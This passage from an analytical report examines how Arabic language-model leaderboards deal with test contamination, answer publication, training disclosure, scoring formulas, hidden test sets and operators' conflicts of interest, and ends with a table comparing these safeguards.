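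Writing new questions and retesting old models on them is expensive, which tends to keep each set small. AraGen had 279 questions at first and 340 after the change. With 340 questions, a score near 57% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, more than the 1.8 points that separated second place from fourth.

The board fell behind its three-month schedule. It would have reached a fifth set of questions in December 2025 had it kept to that schedule, but according to Inception's *Multilingual Leaderboards*, it was on its third in early 2026. Keeping a set in use longer allows the board to rank more models on equal terms, but more developers will have seen the questions through their own servers.

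LiveBench adds and updates questions every month, drawing on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and publishes them. The questions protect against contamination only while they are newer than the models' training data, so the protection weakens as developers release new models. Changing the test can also break the software that runs it. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, the documentation for one such program, warns that a new type of task may need a new scoring method. The program lets users select questions by release date, so they can still repeat an old comparison.

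### Publishing every model's answers

HELM and QIMMA publish all of the models' answers so outsiders can check for scoring errors. In a comparison of eight Arabic boards, AlQadi and colleagues list five that do this, including both versions of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard. They count AraGen among the three that don't, although Inception has published the models' answers to AraGen's first set of questions, along with the judge's marks.

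HELM Arabic published its full requests to the models, so any reader could have seen that some questions referred to a passage that wasn't there. Mai and colleagues announced the correction about six months after the board opened. Publication made the fault easy to see but didn't ensure that anyone would check for it.

Saved answers also let an operator rescore models once someone has found a fault, as Hugging Face did with its mathematics test.

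Publishing the requests reveals the test questions, which developers can then train on. Privacy can also prevent publication. HELM's medical leaderboard withholds some items to comply with rules on health data, according to Truong and colleagues. AraGen publishes questions and answers only after it retires a set. This avoids most of the training problem, but outsiders can find errors only after people have relied on the ranking.

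### Labels for models trained on the board's own tasks

MTEB, the leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, labels each model with the share of the benchmark that is new to it. If a suite has 40 tasks and a developer declares that it trained on data from ten of them, the model is 75% "zero-shot". *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes assessing this share as one of the main parts of keeping the benchmark useful. The label lets readers compare models that had similar preparation, so the board doesn't have to ban training on data from its tasks, which is common and often sensible.

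It depends on developers telling the truth about their training data, and many don't want to disclose it. In a GitHub discussion, the MTEB contributor KennethEnevoldsen called such disclosure "a hard sell". He suggested that developers could instead name the tasks they had not trained on, which would reveal less. Outsiders can't easily check either kind of statement. Another participant hoped that developers would feel less pressure to train for the test if visitors no longer saw the overfitted ranking first.

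A label of this kind also does not cover training on similar material. A developer could raise a model's MMLU score by training it on other multiple-choice questions and still truthfully declare that it had not used the benchmark's data.

*MMTEB* (2025) uses English tasks meant to be new to the models, to try to keep their training from distorting the ranking. This smaller suite ranked models similarly to the full-scale version with only 2% of the documents. The test can therefore be run with much less computation, but the similarity doesn't show whether training had distorted either ranking.

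SILMA.AI checks the models on its Arabic Broad Leaderboard itself instead of relying on declarations. According to Hugging Face, it uses a program that estimates how likely it is that a model saw the test during training. SILMA.AI removes suspicious models, investigates them and can ban their developers. It keeps the method and the threshold secret so that developers can't train a model to pass the check.

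This also means a developer can't check an accusation. On a board with 210 models, ten of them contaminated, a program that detects 80% of the contaminated models but also flags 5% of the others would flag eight contaminated models and ten clean ones. SILMA.AI hasn't published its program's error rates. It also builds Arabic models itself, so it is judging its competitors with a method they can't inspect.

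### Scores by subject

Publishing subject scores is the most direct way to show weaknesses that an average hides, such as Jais 2 70B's poor coding on QIMMA. It takes almost no extra work, because the operator has already run the tests. But each subject score is based on fewer questions than the average.

SILMA.AI reports scores for 22 skills from only 470 questions. Coding, hallucination and two other skills have three questions each, so one answer can change a skill's score by 33 points. Readers can use these scores to find examples worth reading, but not to choose between two models.

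Large tests have a milder form of this problem. BALSAM's LLM judge ranked an older 13-billion-parameter Jais model 16th of 22 overall but first at summarising, with a score of 2.05 out of 3. Human markers ranked it 19th at summarising. They marked only about 20 summarising questions, and the judge's top nine models were within 0.1 points of one another, so chance or a difference in taste could explain the disagreement. The model's score of 0.66 for labelling the parts of a text, against 1.99 for the best model, is much stronger evidence of weakness.

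Extra columns can also mislead if the scoring formula links them. AraGen's judge marks each answer for correctness, completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The first two marks are 0 or 1, and the other four run from 1 to 5. If c1 and c2 are correctness and completeness, and a, b, d and e are the other four marks, then the score for one answer is:

score = c1 × (1 + c2 + (a − 1)/4 + (b − 1)/4 + (d − 1)/4 + (e − 1)/4) / 6

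A wrong answer has c1 = 0, so it scores zero in every column, even if it was polite and harmless. On the new questions, o1 scored 75.88% for correctness and 75.59% for harmlessness. About a quarter of its answers were wrong and nearly all the others were harmless, but a reader could take the harmlessness score to mean that a quarter were harmful. Inception found that most of the six measures were almost perfectly correlated and acknowledged that the zeroing rule limits what the measures can show.

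### Public corrections and retirement rules

A useful correction includes a date, a description of the fault and the scores it affected. Mai and colleagues gave the date, the two version numbers and links to the relevant code changes, but did not list the scores that changed. Hugging Face gave the size of the largest effects of the AlGhafa fault but did not name the models.

Operators should also record deliberate changes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) notes that on 14 April the organisation changed the human standard for its reasoning games from the second-best person on each level to the median person. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 1.0 to 1.15 times that standard. Without this note, a model would appear to have improved if its score rose because the standard had become easier. Such records take little effort to keep, but they help only readers who check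 them.

Retirement rules set when a leaderboard will remove a test or an entry. AraGen retires tests by date. Hugging Face's rule for version 2 of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard was to remove saturated and machine-translated tests, but it set no threshold for saturation. Google's Android Bench logs the date it archives each entry. According to Android Developers, Android Bench archived Claude Opus 4.6 on the day it added Claude Opus 4.8, but the log entry includes no reason.

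An operator could announce a fixed criterion for retiring tests, such as dropping a test once the gap between the first and fifth models is smaller than the margin of error. Without one, an operator that also builds models could find a good reason to retire whichever test its own model does worst on. But a strict rule might remove an old, cheap model that many people still use.

### Who may see the questions?

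Hiding a test makes it harder to train on, but outsiders then can't look for wrong answers in the key, confirm that every developer faced the same questions, or find out who saw the questions in advance. They have to trust the operator, which also decides who may enter and when to make exceptions.

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answer key and scoring) secret and publishing its design (what it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). They base this on the SAT, an American college entrance test. The College Board keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

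They also draw on economic theory, including a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) in which the person setting a test hides how much each part counts. Suppose a developer can gain ten points, divided as it likes between two tests. If it knows that the first test counts for 80%, it will put all its effort there. If the operator will instead toss a coin to decide which test counts for 80%, putting all the effort into one test adds either 8 points or 2 to the overall score, for an average of 5. Dividing the effort equally always adds 5, so a developer that dislikes risk will work on both.

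Truong and colleagues count the formula for combining scores as part of the content, so they would keep it secret too. That would discourage developers from working only on the tests with the most weight. But readers could no longer check whether first place depends on the weights, as it did for Jais 2 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on QIMMA. An operator could preserve that check by hiding the questions but publishing the formula and the score on each test.

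Publishing the design doesn't reveal faults in the questions either. Al-Matham and colleagues describe BALSAM's design at length, and outsiders still can't tell how many of its answer keys are wrong. An independent reviewer could estimate this by checking 300 questions picked at random, which is less than 1% of BALSAM's test. If the reviewer found no faults, one could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the questions were faulty. Scale said in 2024 that it planned to have trusted outside organisations review its work, but did not name them.

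Truong and colleagues report that the American standards agency NIST runs well-trusted tests of face recognition on secret images. Unlike most operators of language-model leaderboards, NIST publishes its procedures and detailed results and has no commercial stake in who wins.

### Money and control

An operator has a conflict of interest if it could gain from a particular result, even if it never acts on that interest. These conflicts are common among Arabic leaderboards because the organisations with the money and expertise to run one often build Arabic models themselves.

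| Board | Organisation with an interest | Reason for the interest | Safeguards the operator describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard | TII | It sponsored the computing and builds Falcon models | Public questions, harness and answers |
| QIMMA | TII | It runs the board and builds Falcon models | Public code and answers |
| HELM Arabic and HELM Arabic Enterprise | Arabic.AI | It helped produce both boards and has models on them | Public requests and answers, open harness |
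| AraGen | Inception | It runs the board and builds Jais models | Publication of old questions and answers |
| BALSAM | SDAIA | It helped launch the board and developed ALLaM | Only a small group sees the test |
| Arabic Broad Leaderboard | SILMA.AI | It runs the board and builds SILMA models | Public questions and answers |
| SEAL | Scale AI | It sells data to developers whose models it ranks | Published methods, planned outside review |

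TII's models have not obviously benefited. Neither of the two models that have led version 2 of the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard came from TII, and the main results table for QIMMA contains no Falcon model. But TII's staff created or adapted three of QIMMA's 14 benchmarks, which make up 21% of the average. When the QIMMA team audited the benchmarks, it discarded only one of the 2,609 questions in TII's science test, compared with about 3% of those in ArabicMMLU. The science test may just have been cleaner. The team reworded most of the prompts in TII's two programming benchmarks, so it was not generally lenient with TII's work. An audit by another group would still be more convincing.

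Arabic.AI's case needs more scrutiny because its model, LLM-X, had the highest average on HELM Arabic and came first on six of the seven benchmarks. Stanford CRFM reports that LLM-X also came first on HELM Arabic Enterprise, with a score of 0.826 out of 1, and that the best open general-purpose model scored 0.738.

For the first board, the choice of tests gives some protection because Mai and colleagues used an existing suite that Arabic.AI had not assembled. The answers are public, which also makes it hard to score models unfairly. But public answers don't show what LLM-X learned in training, and every developer had access to those benchmarks. LLM-X also faced fewer strong competitors because the operators had excluded models whose reasoning can't be switched off, such as Google's Gemini 3.

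The Enterprise board offers less protection, because its tasks are new. Stanford CRFM says that legal experts wrote the legal questions and that the financial ones were machine-translated from English textbooks. It doesn't say whether Arabic.AI's staff prepared any of the material or whether the people training LLM-X could see it. LLM-X got every multiple-choice finance question right, but other models also did well, so the test may just have been easy. A good check would be to run LLM-X on hidden Arabic questions from an organisation with no stake in the result.

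Bias can also arise when everyone acts honestly. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) simulated two companies that each sell training data and judge models, with GPT-4o as one company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the other. Each company wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set. Each company then judged both copies' answers to 805 new requests.

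| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Each judge favored the copy it had helped train more than the other judge did. Claude's votes put Claude's copy 81 rating points ahead, while GPT-4o's votes put GPT-4o's copy 7 points ahead. Bansal and Maini calculate a bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes. The experiment had no neutral third judge, so it can't show how much of the bias came from each judge. It also used language models in place of the human experts that Scale employs. Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in SEAL's actual rankings.

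They suggest that operators publish their financial interests and keep the staff who sell data separate from those who test models, as financial firms do. Stanford CRFM and Hugging Face name Arabic.AI and TII as partners, which meets part of the first suggestion. Their announcements don't describe any separation between the people who build models and the people who prepare the tests.

### Rules against problems

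| Rule | Averages that hide weaknesses | Gaming | Stale results | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on submissions | No effect | Small effect, and only if the questions are secret | May delay new models | Honest developers wait |
| Hidden test set | No effect | Strong against memorised questions, weak against practice on similar ones | No direct effect | Outsiders can't check the questions |
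| Scheduled replacement | No effect | Strong against leaked questions | Strong against saturation, if the operator keeps to the schedule | New questions, and retests of old models |
| Publication of every answer | Readers can see what a model gets wrong | Exposes nonsense answers, but reveals the questions | Makes rescoring cheap | Developers can train on the questions |
| Training labels | No effect | Partial, and dependent on honest declarations | No effect | Developers must disclose training data |
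| Scores by subject | Strong, if each subject has enough questions | No effect | No effect | Small samples can mislead |
| Public corrections | No effect | No direct effect | Strong against known errors | Staff time, and some embarrassment |
| Stated retirement policy | No effect | Limits an operator's freedom to favour a model | Strong against saturated tests and old entries | Some useful entries disappear |
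| Disclosure of interests | No effect | Warns readers but prevents nothing | No effect | Very little |
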